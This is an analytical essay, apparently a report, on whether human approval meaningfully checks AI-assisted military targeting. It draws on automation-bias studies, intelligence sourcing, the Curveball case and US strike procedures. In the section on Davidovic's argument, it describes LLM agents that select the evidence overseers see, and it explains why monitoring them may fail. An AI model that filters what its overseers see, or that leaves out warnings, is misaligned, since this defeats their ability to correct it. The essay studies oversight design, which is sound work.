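The main objection to these rules is that they delay 684 recommendations, and some of those targets may kill people in the meantime. In an opinion piece for Israel National News that Lebanon24 summarises, Amy Neustein argues that Israel needed fast automated analysis because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and foreign governments were pressing Israel to shorten the campaign. She adds that relying only on human checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods.

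Delaying strikes for review leads to deaths in some cases. As a rough calculation, suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a review catches 80% of those, and each wrong strike would kill five people. The review then saves an average of 0.4 lives per recommendation (10% × 80% × 5). The other 90% of recommendations are correct, so the delay does more harm than good only if delaying a correct strike leads to more than about 0.44 deaths on average (0.4 ÷ 90%). This calculation counts all lives equally and ignores correct recommendations that reviewers reject by mistake.

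A rocket crew about to fire at a town could easily pass that level. A junior militant at home with his family probably wouldn't, unless he was likely to kill someone in the hours the check took. The sources said the army attacked such men at home because they were easier to find there, which is a matter of convenience. For the rocket crew, the checking should be done in advance, by agreeing on what counts as a launcher and keeping the list of protected sites current.

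Neustein's comparison also leaves out the option of using the software with more reviewers. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). That is about 320 a day. Reviewing each one for two hours would have taken about 54 people working 12 hours a day, or perhaps 100 with time off. Trained analysts were probably scarce, strikes came in bursts, and two hours may be too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group. But even several hundred reviewers would be few for an army fighting a war of that size.

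## How the choice of what to show affects approval

Even an army with hundreds of reviewers has to decide what each of them sees. An officer or a program picks the images and reports for a target file, puts them in order and writes the summary at the top. The approver keeps the formal power to refuse, but most careful approvers will agree if the file contains only the evidence for using force.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A rule requiring human approval gives approvers only the power to intervene. Whether they know enough to recognise a problem depends largely on whoever prepares the file.

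### How selection changes the value of evidence

Suppose intelligence staff hold 20 independent reports on a building that is equally likely to be a barracks or a block of flats. About 60% of reports on a barracks mention soldiers, compared with 20% of reports on flats. A commander receives three of the reports, chosen at random, and all three mention soldiers. Each report multiplies the odds that it is a barracks by three (60 ÷ 20), so the commander should be about 96% sure that it is one.

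Now suppose a program searches the 20 reports and forwards three that mention soldiers. A barracks would almost always produce at least three such reports, but a block of flats would also do so about 79% of the time. The same three reports now raise the probability of a barracks only from 50% to about 56%.

None of the three reports is false, but the commander can't tell from reading them how the program chose them. If the file had one extra line showing that only four of the 20 reports mentioned soldiers, the commander could be almost certain that the building was a block of flats.

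The program's search in this example was reasonable, since an analyst looking for barracks would also search for soldiers. Nobody can read everything, so some selection is unavoidable. The danger is that the approver mistakes the selected evidence for a fair sample.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that when AI agents select what the approver sees, the approver has no real judgement to make. In the agents she describes, a large language model plans the steps, chooses the tools and assesses the results. She illustrates the work they might do with Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril that merges drone, camera and radar feeds into one picture. She notes there is no public evidence that Lattice itself relies on such an agent.

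Suppose a commander asks an agent, in plain language, which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could send a drone for a better view, trust a camera over a radar, and split the task into smaller ones. It could also use a stored record that tree shade had changed a vehicle's apparent colour in an earlier search. It would determine when it had enough evidence to stop and whether to consult a human at all. Davidovic groups these abilities into initiative, interpretation, goal-oriented behaviour and dynamic memory. They make agents useful, but they also let agents make choices that people used to make. Stored records may lead an agent to treat two situations differently when they look identical to the commander.

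Davidovic then sets a minimum standard for human judgement. A person's judgement must help explain why the strike hit this target and not another. It isn't enough that the strike would not have happened without a person's signature. She says the main explanations are the intentions behind the operation and the data about possible targets. If an agent interprets the intentions and selects the data, the commander's approval explains very little. The same is true of the prosecutor's signature in her analogy of the withheld alibi. She concludes that reasoning over the agent's selection "does not meet the conditions of human judgment in any substantive sense".

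Davidovic also answers two objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She replies that the agent keeps revising its sub-goals as conditions change, so the developers' intentions end up too far from the outcome to explain it. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI tool that also interprets what it sees.

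She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to merge data or manage battles in lethal settings, now or in the foreseeable future. But she considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends new testing methods, stronger oversight, and less reliance on human control as a safeguard where it can't work.

### Whether human staff are any different

Human staff also filter what commanders see, but this doesn't fully defeat Davidovic's argument. If an analyst leaves out a report, a human judgement still explains the strike, though not the commander's, whereas there may be no such judgement if an AI agent leaves it out. This matters for responsibility because investigators can question an analyst, and a court can punish one who was dishonest.

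A commander with a one-sided file is equally unable to spot an error in the recommendation whether a captain or a program prepared the file. Having a human select the evidence therefore doesn't give the commander an informed veto.

If one of 10 analysts habitually ignores reports from local police, that affects a tenth of the files, but if a software agent prepares every file and has the same habit, it affects them all. The agent is easier to test, though, because testers can run it on the same case many times, changing one report each time to see whether the summary changes, while a human analyst would remember the case.

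Davidovic's conclusion seems too strong for systems that let the approver see more than the selected evidence. In the barracks example, a commander who knows what the program searched for, sees the count and can open the other 17 reports is reasoning about more than the program's subset. Her argument is more convincing when nobody can examine what the agent left out, or when there are so many cases that nobody does.

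### Adding a verdict to a pair of faces

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, compared the influence of human and computer verdicts by asking volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. A control group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for the other. Within each of these two groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no useful information.

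Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the pairs of different people when the label said "same", 17% when it said "different", and 19% when there was no label. Human and computer labels had nearly identical effects, even though 18% of volunteers asked about other people said they didn't trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

Average accuracy was between 73% and 75% whatever the label said, because the "same" label led volunteers to accept more true pairs as well as more false ones. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this effect.

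An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues found that volunteers could tell the pairs apart about as well with labels as without them, but the "same" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. If so, telling reviewers to look more carefully may not help much, because they are already looking. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, later found that an algorithm's verdict had more influence when masks covered part of the faces. This is a concern for police work, since poor images also make faces harder to judge.

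Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used real verdicts instead of arbitrary ones. Their software correctly classified all 160 pairs, of which only 10% showed different people. Participants judged each pair first unaided and then with the software's output. One group saw a similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch".

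Both outputs improved participants' ability to tell the pairs apart by about the same amount. But the group that saw only the verdict was more inclined to say "match", and the verdict changed their confidence about as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones. Participants who saw the score adjusted their confidence less when it was close to the threshold. The score helped here because it was real, unlike the random scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

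Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on machine advice in a national-security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft with help from an aid described as human or AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A brief introductory course could therefore make approvers trust a system too much. But the researchers did not assign people different amounts of knowledge, so another difference between them may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, not officers deciding whether to fire.

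### The order and layout of candidate lists

A face search that returns a list leaves more of the choice to the analyst, but the order of the list can influence that choice. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment by Dror and colleagues with professional fingerprint examiners. The researchers ran real database searches, then shuffled the results before giving them to the examiners. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

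Some examiners have since proposed that software should hide the scores and shuffle every list. This removes the bias but also discards useful information, because good software usually ranks the right person near the top. An analyst with 243 shuffled faces would have to give them all equal attention, and longer lists cause more errors. A sensible compromise would be for the software to select the 10 best matches, then hide their order and scores.

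Even without misleading cues, people make many mistakes with these lists. White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud (*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, 2015). Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students.

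Later research suggests that choosing the right staff may help more than experience. Highly trained facial examiners consistently do better than novices in other face-matching tests, although Stewart and Kukucka put even professional examiners' average error rate at around 30% in simulated searches. *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, a follow-up to the passport research, covers which staff should do the task and how to choose them.

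Layout also seems to matter. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, modelled an experiment on the Italian police's system, which always returns 50 candidates. They showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds, then a list of 50 faces that did not always include it. Participants who saw several faces at once in a grid were right about 67% of the lists, compared with 56% for those who saw four at a time in a column and 57% for those who saw one at a time. When the right person was absent, people using the grid wrongly chose someone 28% of the time, compared with about 40% for the other layouts.

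This conflicts with Stewart and Kukucka's advice to show candidates one at a time, so that people don't simply choose the closest face. They based that advice on research into eyewitnesses, who rely on memory, whereas an analyst can put the two photographs side by side. Naser and colleagues' participants could also compare photographs side by side, but they had to memorise the face first, and each experimental group had only 20 people. Neither study settles which layout police should use, and a department could test both layouts on its own analysts.

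The Italian system displays similarity percentages, which police officers there are sometimes told to disregard. In the experiment, the percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy. But when participants saw faces one at a time and were told to ignore the percentages, they made about 47 side-by-side comparisons, compared with 27 when there were no percentages. The extra comparisons did not make them more accurate. If a department doesn't want analysts to use a number, hiding it is probably better than telling them to ignore it.

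### Whether explanations help

A program can also write a justification for its recommendation. In some studies these explanations let people use the advice more efficiently, while in others they made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants saw each verdict with a certainty figure, and could click to open the two documents it was based on. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the program's uncertainty, and a third received neither. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

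Participants used 73% of the program's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The explanations did not significantly change either figure, but they reduced how much people read. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Reading less is reasonable if the explanation is an accurate summary. But these explanations supported the program's verdict whether it was right or wrong, so a reader who skipped the documents could miss an error.

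Some participants found mistakes by comparing the explanations with the documents. That may be why, unlike in some earlier research, the explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong verdicts. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group without the documents.

Participants in effect refused 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones. At those rates, an approver who reviewed 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, would stop about six of the wrong ones and 24 of the right ones. About 5% of the recommendations that went ahead would be wrong, down from 10%. The participants had up to five minutes to check each claim, far more than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender.

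The researchers had also removed the names of the documents' sources. Participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some took statistics as a sign of credibility. An approver who reads an unsourced summary could make the same mistake with a precise figure such as "14 armed men".

### Wording and default options

The question on the screen can also affect what people pay attention to. When Warren and colleagues piloted their study, they first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, and participants concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the program. Participants paid more attention to the program after the researchers changed the options to "use AI prediction" and "do more research" and added a time limit. This is weak evidence, because the pilot had only five participants and the researchers made both changes at once. But it suggests that a commander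 asked "Is this a rocket launcher?" may examine different things than one asked "Do you approve this recommendation?"

A description of the software can also influence people before they see any evidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, it mattered whether the aid was described as highly competent or less so. A commander who has heard only that a system is "combat-proven" may approve more of its recommendations than one who knows its error rate in snow.

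A default is what happens if the approver does nothing. Approvers sometimes don't know what the default is. The Patriot officer, for example, did not realise that readying the launchers would let them fire. A safer default would require the approver to take a separate action to approve, with neither answer selected in advance.

Defaults also affect what people read. In earlier studies of AI systems that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. In Warren and colleagues' study, the documents were in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap, but moving a document closer to the decision takes little work. The most important item, such as the newest dated image, should be open from the start.

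### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Perhaps the simplest way to protect approvers' independence is to ask for their judgement before showing them the machine's. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, with 129 people and 78 pairs of faces. Participants saw each pair for two, five or 10 seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer.

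Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's, because they kept overruling it when it was right. On the few pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, because many people gave up a correct answer. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of trials, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

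Participants in the experiment couldn't look at the faces again before their final answer, so it made sense for them to defer to a system that was usually right. A detective who could return to the photographs might do better.

Judging first is more useful if the organisation treats disagreement between the person and the system as a warning and sends the case to someone else, instead of asking the same person to reconcile the two answers. At the accuracy levels in this study, a person and a system that made errors independently would disagree on about 37 of 100 pairs. A second reviewer could concentrate on those 37, which would include about five of the system's seven or eight errors, along with 32 cases the system had got right.

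In practice the 37 would probably include fewer of the errors. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between human and machine ratings of matching pairs, so some faces are probably hard for both. Their experiment also suggests that machine verdicts can influence the first answer, because participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to say "match" to new pairs before seeing the software's verdict on them.

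Having an officer judge the evidence before seeing the recommendation doesn't correct a biased selection of evidence. An officer who had independently judged the Minab school from the same outdated record would probably have made the same mistake.

### Access to sources and a field for contrary evidence

Direct access to sources addresses the problem of selection if approvers can open the material the program left out as well as the material it cited. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study could open only the two documents the program had used. In the barracks example, that would be like letting the commander open the three selected reports but not the other 17.

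Few approvers would have time to read all 17, so the file also needs a summary of the evidence against the recommendation. An organisation could make this a mandatory field. If staff were only asked to enter any contrary evidence, they would probably write "none known". It would be better to ask them what they searched, when, and what they found, so that the approver could tell a search that found nothing from no search at all.

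A file could say "none known" about contrary evidence because a search found none or because nobody searched, and the difference can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a proper search finds contrary evidence for seven of those 10 and for none of the other 93. The chance that a recommendation is wrong falls from 10% to about 3% after a search that finds nothing, but stays at 10% if nobody searches.

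An alternative called evaluative AI replaces the recommendation with the evidence for and against each possible answer. It could show that an object's outline suggests a rocket launcher and its position at a depot suggests a bus. No verdict would influence the approver, but the program would still choose which evidence to show. Warren and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their explanations of uncertainty also listed points on both sides, and some participants found them contradictory and confusing. People who received these explanations relied on 32% of the wrong verdicts, not significantly less than the other participants.

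Any extra field also takes effort. Faas and colleagues gave academics 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's known weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases. Software could fill in routine parts of the field, such as the date of the newest image, and leave staff to investigate apparent inconsistencies.

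### A second person or system arguing against

The staff who fill in a mandatory field still want the recommendation approved. An organisation could instead assign someone to argue against the recommendation, as special advocates do with secret evidence in some courts. That person needs different information or a different method, because a second program that read the same database as the first would have found no evidence against the Minab target.

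Davidovic's answer about monitoring also applies when one agent argues for a strike and another argues against it. A commander who reads both arguments still depends on what the agents include. The commander would be better off than with one agent, because arguing against the strike involves looking for what the first agent left out. But if both agents use the same language model, they may overlook the same things.

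The opponent must also be able to concede. If every file arrives with an equally forceful objection, the approver learns nothing from it, just as they learn nothing from identical labels. An opponent who can report "I looked for these four things and found no problem" helps the approver distinguish between cases.

For face matches, Stewart and Kukucka recommend a qualified second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. This is easy to arrange when both examiners can see the photographs, but harder for a target file, because its title may already call the building a headquarters.

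### Who controls the display

The unit that needs approvals is a poor choice to decide which items always appear on the screen, because even honest staff may add what helps them finish a case and drop what slows them down. The missing altitude on the Vincennes's large screens shows how much one omitted item can matter.

A separate office could set a short list of items that approvers must see, such as the date of each image, the number of reports the search left out, and any disagreement among analysts. Davidovic suggests that some parts of an agent's control system should work without a language model interpreting them. The rules for these items are a good candidate, because an agent that can judge a warning irrelevant could leave it out.

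The office could also use Howard and colleagues' method to measure how much the display influences reviewers. Testers would show two groups the same past cases, with one difference between the displays, and compare how many each group approved. In the face experiment, changing the label raised wrong acceptances from 17% to 25%. If adding a written justification raised approval of known bad targets by the same eight percentage points, the office would have a good reason to remove the justification.

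Stewart and Kukucka describe another check that works with live face searches. Police could add faces of people who can't be the culprit, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Suppose these make up half of each candidate list and resemble the culprit as closely as the other faces do. If analysts choose a dead person in 10 of 100 searches, they have probably also chosen about 10 living innocent people. Police could then estimate their own error rate without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

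For target files, the office would need access to everything the recommending staff can see, including secret intelligence. Otherwise it couldn't tell what the display left out.

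## Secret intelligence and who is allowed to see it

Intelligence services withhold some of their evidence from almost everyone, including the people who order strikes based on it. An office that checked target files for missing evidence would therefore soon find reports it wasn't allowed to open.

Intelligence services' most serious reason for restricting access is the danger to informants. If a militant group learns that someone reported a meeting of five people, it has five suspects. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, exposed Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States, and the Soviet authorities executed about ten of them. Ames had passed the CIA's vetting, so vetting readers isn't enough to protect informants. A service also has to limit how many people read its reports.

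Services also fear losing a method of collection. A group that discovers its phones are tapped will change them, and the service will no longer hear its calls. A service that receives a foreign partner's report also usually agrees not to pass it on without permission, because partners who expect leaks stop sharing.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Under its directive *ICD 710*, whoever produces a piece of information decides how secret it is and who may receive it. They must choose the lowest classification and loosest restrictions that apply.

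### Clearances, compartments and tear lines

A security clearance means that a government has vetted someone and trusts them with secrets up to a certain level, such as top secret. They also need a work-related reason to read a particular file, a requirement officials call need-to-know. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. A general with a top-secret clearance can therefore order an attack without being allowed to read the report that prompted it.

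To share the content more widely, services write a sanitised version below a "tear line", so called because staff could once tear off the bottom of a printed page and pass it on. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes, defines a tear line as a portion that gives "the substance of a more highly classified or controlled report" without identifying sensitive sources or methods. Authors must write this portion for as many readers as the rules allow.

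### How one source can look like three

Suppose a service wants to know whether a village workshop contains rockets. The full report, above the tear line, reads:

> A driver who delivers flour to the village told our officer on 3 May that his cousin had seen rockets in the workshop. The driver owes the workshop's owner money.

Below the tear line, it reads:

> A source with access to the village reported in early May that the workshop contains rockets.

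The sanitised version keeps the claim, the place and the approximate date. It leaves out the cousin, so a second-hand story sounds like something the source saw. It also leaves out the debt that gives the driver a reason to want the workshop destroyed.

The driver also talks to an allied service, which sends its own sanitised report of rockets in the workshop. He then repeats the story to his brother by phone, and a listening station records the call. The approver now has three reports, from an informant, a foreign partner and an intercepted conversation.

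Suppose the approver thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of rockets in the workshop, and that a report like this is four times as likely if the rockets are there as if they aren't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and raise the chance to 94%, but three versions of one story multiply the odds only by four and raise the chance to 50%. The debt and the cousin should lower that chance further.

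A rule requiring two kinds of intelligence would not catch this, because the driver's story came from both an informant and an intercepted call. Analysts may miss it too, since each service keeps its informant's name from the other and so neither can discover that they are using the same man.

### Curveball

The best-documented case of this kind did not involve automation. "Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi engineer in Germany who told the country's foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated more than 100 reports from him, according to The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*. He met an American defence official only once, and he seemed hungover at the meeting. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no such laboratories.

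President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out why American intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been so wrong. The WMD Commission, which reported in 2005, had unrestricted access to the documents behind the agencies' judgements, from raw operational messages to finished reports, and interviewed hundreds of officials. It found that the president's daily briefings had given the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

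Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball before the war. When the CIA manager Margaret Henoch asked the German service about him, it refused to certify his information or let the CIA see the transcripts of his interviews, according to the National Security Archive. In late January 2003, State Department staff reviewed Secretary of State Colin Powell's upcoming speech to the UN Security Council on Iraq's weapons without knowing about the dispute inside the CIA.

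Powell told the Council about an "eyewitness" to the laboratories. He later said that CIA director George Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him the intelligence was "solid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. The German officer who supervised the case said his service had always told the Americans that Curveball's account was "not proven".

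CIA officers told the commission that they had tried to warn their superiors. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that one, a division chief, recalled telling the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief also recalled warning Tenet by phone at about midnight before the speech, and said that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Neither McLaughlin nor Tenet recalled the warnings. James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, said he knew of "handling problems" with Curveball, but not that Curveball was the main source for the biological weapons assessments.

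In his *Statement of John E. McLaughlin* (2005), McLaughlin wrote that he would have kept the reporting out of Powell's speech if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. He added that the alleged meeting was not on his calendar and that nobody had sent him the warning in writing. The accounts can't all be right, but in all of them Powell approved the speech without knowing how weak the source was.

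Powell could have judged the claim without knowing Curveball's name if someone had told him that the claim depended mainly on one man, that the CIA had never questioned that man, and that the service that had questioned him would not vouch for what he said.

### What approvers of US strikes have received

The United States has also relied on secret sources to kill people away from declared battlefields, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* uses a leaked Pentagon study to describe how this worked in 2011 and 2012. Staff summarised the case against a person on a "baseball card", which went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary to the president. President Obama approved each target but not each strike, and the military then had 60 days to act. Before a strike, it had to be nearly certain that the target was present,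 based on two forms of intelligence and with no intelligence to the contrary. Any of the officials who had to agree, including the US ambassador, could stop the strike by objecting.

At the end of June 2012 there were only 16 authorised targets in Yemen and four in Somalia, which left time for scrutiny. But the military relied heavily on intercepted communications, many of which came from foreign governments that may have had their own agendas.

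In Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, the law professor Gregory McNeal describes what the cards contained. Each card was a slide with the person's photograph, rank, links to attacks and perhaps a phone number or vehicle. It also gave specific intelligence supporting the nomination and the source of that intelligence. The underlying reports and a record of the gaps in the intelligence stayed in an electronic folder. Approvers could open the folder, but McNeal notes that they might not ask for more, because they assumed that earlier vetting had removed the doubtful names. He adds that people who had not collected the intelligence reviewed the folders independently.

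The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required that approvers receive some contrary evidence. An agency that nominated a known person for killing had to write a profile that noted gaps in the intelligence and any inconclusive or contradictory reports. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote a separate assessment. Senior officials then had to consider credible information that cast doubt on the case, and whether a strike would compromise a source. If department heads disagreed and the agency still wanted to proceed, the president decided.

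These rules left gaps. The profile drew mainly on "disseminated" information, meaning reports that agencies had already circulated. Agencies also had to add whatever else a thorough profile needed, but a warning given only orally, like those about Curveball, could easily have gone unrecorded. The profile requirement also covered only strikes on identified individuals. Each agency's own plan set the process for strikes on other targets, such as a vehicle bomb.

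President Trump replaced the policy with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies could now seek approval for a whole set of targets at once, with supporting intelligence. The NCTC had to coordinate an assessment only "where feasible". The published text contains no requirement to report contradictory intelligence, although officials removed parts of the document before release.

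President Biden's 2022 *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required him to approve each named target. The agency had to explain why the person met the criteria, and the NCTC had to write its own intelligence assessment. Kokotakis (2023) reports that the government declassified only part of the memorandum. The released text omits most of the list of what an assessment had to contain, so outsiders can't tell whether assessments had to mention contradictory reports.

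In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive giving commanders more freedom to choose targets, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. The government doesn't appear to have published the text, so the public doesn't know what approvers must now see, or whether older conditions, such as two independent forms of intelligence, still apply. A White House spokesman told the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) that the administration would not tolerate bureaucracy that kept "warfighters from doing their job". A senior defence official told CBS that the streamlined process could weaken terrorist groups faster but carried a higher risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

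Recent strikes on boats that the administration accuses of smuggling drugs suggest that it sometimes demands less evidence. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials had said they "do not need to positively identify individuals" on a vessel before striking it. According to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, she said they only had to "prove a connection" to one of the listed gangs. The Pentagon had by then acknowledged 14 strikes that killed 61 people. Seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it didn't know exactly whom it was killing. If the standard is a connection between the boat and a gang, an approver doesn't need to ask whether someone aboard is a passenger who knows nothing about the cargo.

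### Stating confidence and sources

US intelligence analysts work under published standards. The National Intelligence University traces them partly to the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used terms for confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether reports properly expressed uncertainty. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence in a judgement and explain the basis for it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence revised the standards in 2015 and approved them again in 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

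ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst could write that the workshop very likely contains rockets, then add that confidence is low because the claim comes from one second-hand source. The analyst must put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences so that readers don't confuse them.

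Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a report must also help readers judge "the quality and scope" of its sources. Analysts can do this with citations, a short description of each source, and a summary of how strong the sources are overall. But the directive applies only to the report types each agency designates, so it would not automatically cover an automated target recommendation.

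A program that combines many feeds could meet parts of these standards better than people do. It could attach the date and origin of every item to its recommendation, which would have been useful at Minab. Stating confidence would be harder. Two targets could both receive a score of 90%, one based on five images taken that morning and the other on a single 10-year-old record. Even a well-calibrated score gives only the likelihood, so the program would also need to describe the evidence behind it.

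Independence is the hardest requirement to meet, because tear lines remove the information a program would need to recognise that reports share a source. Given the three workshop reports, it would probably count them separately and arrive at 94%. The problem could be common in a system like Maven, which takes in so many feeds. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a system against the analytic standards.

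One remedy would be to give each informant a random code that stays on the sanitised reports, but someone who collected 20 reports with the same code could work out who had been present at all 20 events. A safer option would be a program that keeps the codes in a closed registry and shows analysts only how many separate sources a set of reports has. But allied services would have to contribute their informants' identities, which many would refuse to do, and a spy who got into the registry could expose all the informants at once.

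### How much to tell the approver

The simplest solution is to clear approvers to see everything. This suits a president who considers 20 names, but not a campaign with hundreds of approvers. If each reader had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with 20 readers and 39% with 500. Full access also reveals details that approvers don't need, such as the flour driver's name, which wouldn't help a commander judge whether there were rockets in the workshop.

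Services could instead disclose how reliable and independent the sources are without identifying them. For the workshop, they could write: "All three reports come from one person, who did not see the rockets and may have a personal motive." American police do something similar when they describe an unnamed informant's record to a judge. ODNI's *ICD 208* calls for guidance on how to describe sources at different levels of classification. In a small village, even the sentence about the workshop could help someone find the driver, so only the approver should see it, not everyone who handles the target file. A service may also overrate an informant it recruited, and the approver would have no way to check.

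A cleared deputy could read the full file and check the description against it on the approver's behalf, as special advocates do for people facing secret evidence in some courts. The deputy should work for neither the service that collected the intelligence nor the unit that wants the strike. The NCTC's assessments came close to this under the 2013 rules. The deputy should put any doubts in writing, since CIA officers and leaders were still disputing in 2005 whether anyone had given the warnings about Curveball. A deputy at the CIA could not have read the transcripts that the Germans withheld, but could have told Powell that they were withheld.

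If neither the approver nor a deputy can examine the evidence, the approver could refuse to act on it, but people would sometimes die as a result. Suppose an informant in a bomb-making cell reports that a truck bomb will leave for a crowded market tonight, and that only three people know the plan. Almost any detail about the informant would expose him, and then he couldn't warn anyone about the next attack. A commander with good reason to trust the intelligence service might reasonably stop the truck without seeing the evidence, preferably at a roadblock, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

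The workshop is different because it will still be there next week. The service can use the time to find a second source or get the ally's permission to disclose more, and refusing to strike until it has done so gives it a reason to try.

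## Special advocates and closed hearings

British law has provided for a similar deputy, the special advocate, since 1997. This security-cleared lawyer sees secret evidence and argues for a person who is not allowed to see it. Special advocates work within closed material procedures, which let a judge decide a case partly on such evidence.

### How a closed hearing works

Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office*, describes the procedure in a current case. Abu Faraj al-Libi, whom the United States holds at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government. He says that its intelligence services sent questions for his interrogators at secret CIA sites when they knew, or should have known, that he was being tortured. The services' files are secret, so the case goes through these stages:

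1. The government asks the court for a declaration that it may apply to use closed material. The judge must find that the case would otherwise require someone to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. In practice the excluded person almost always chooses one from a list of cleared lawyers.
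3. The advocate talks to the person and their ordinary lawyers, and learns their side of the case.
4. The government gives the advocate the secret material. From then on, the advocate may not discuss the case with the person or their lawyers without the court's permission, and the government can object to a request. The person's lawyer can still write to the advocate, who may only acknowledge the letter.
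5. The advocate argues that some of the material is safe to disclose, either in full or as a gist, a summary with enough detail for the person to answer it.
6. The judge hears the case in open and closed sessions. In the closed sessions, the advocate questions the government's witnesses and argues against its case.
7. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the excluded person can't read.

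Courts also have an older way of handling secrets, called public interest immunity. The judge weighs the harm from disclosure against the needs of justice, and if secrecy prevails, neither side can use the document. In a closed procedure, the judge can rely on the secret document. Farbey (2026) explains in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* that the judge in a closed procedure does no such weighing and must let the government withhold material if disclosure would damage national security. Approvers of force are in a similar position to that judge, because they act on secret evidence instead of setting it aside.

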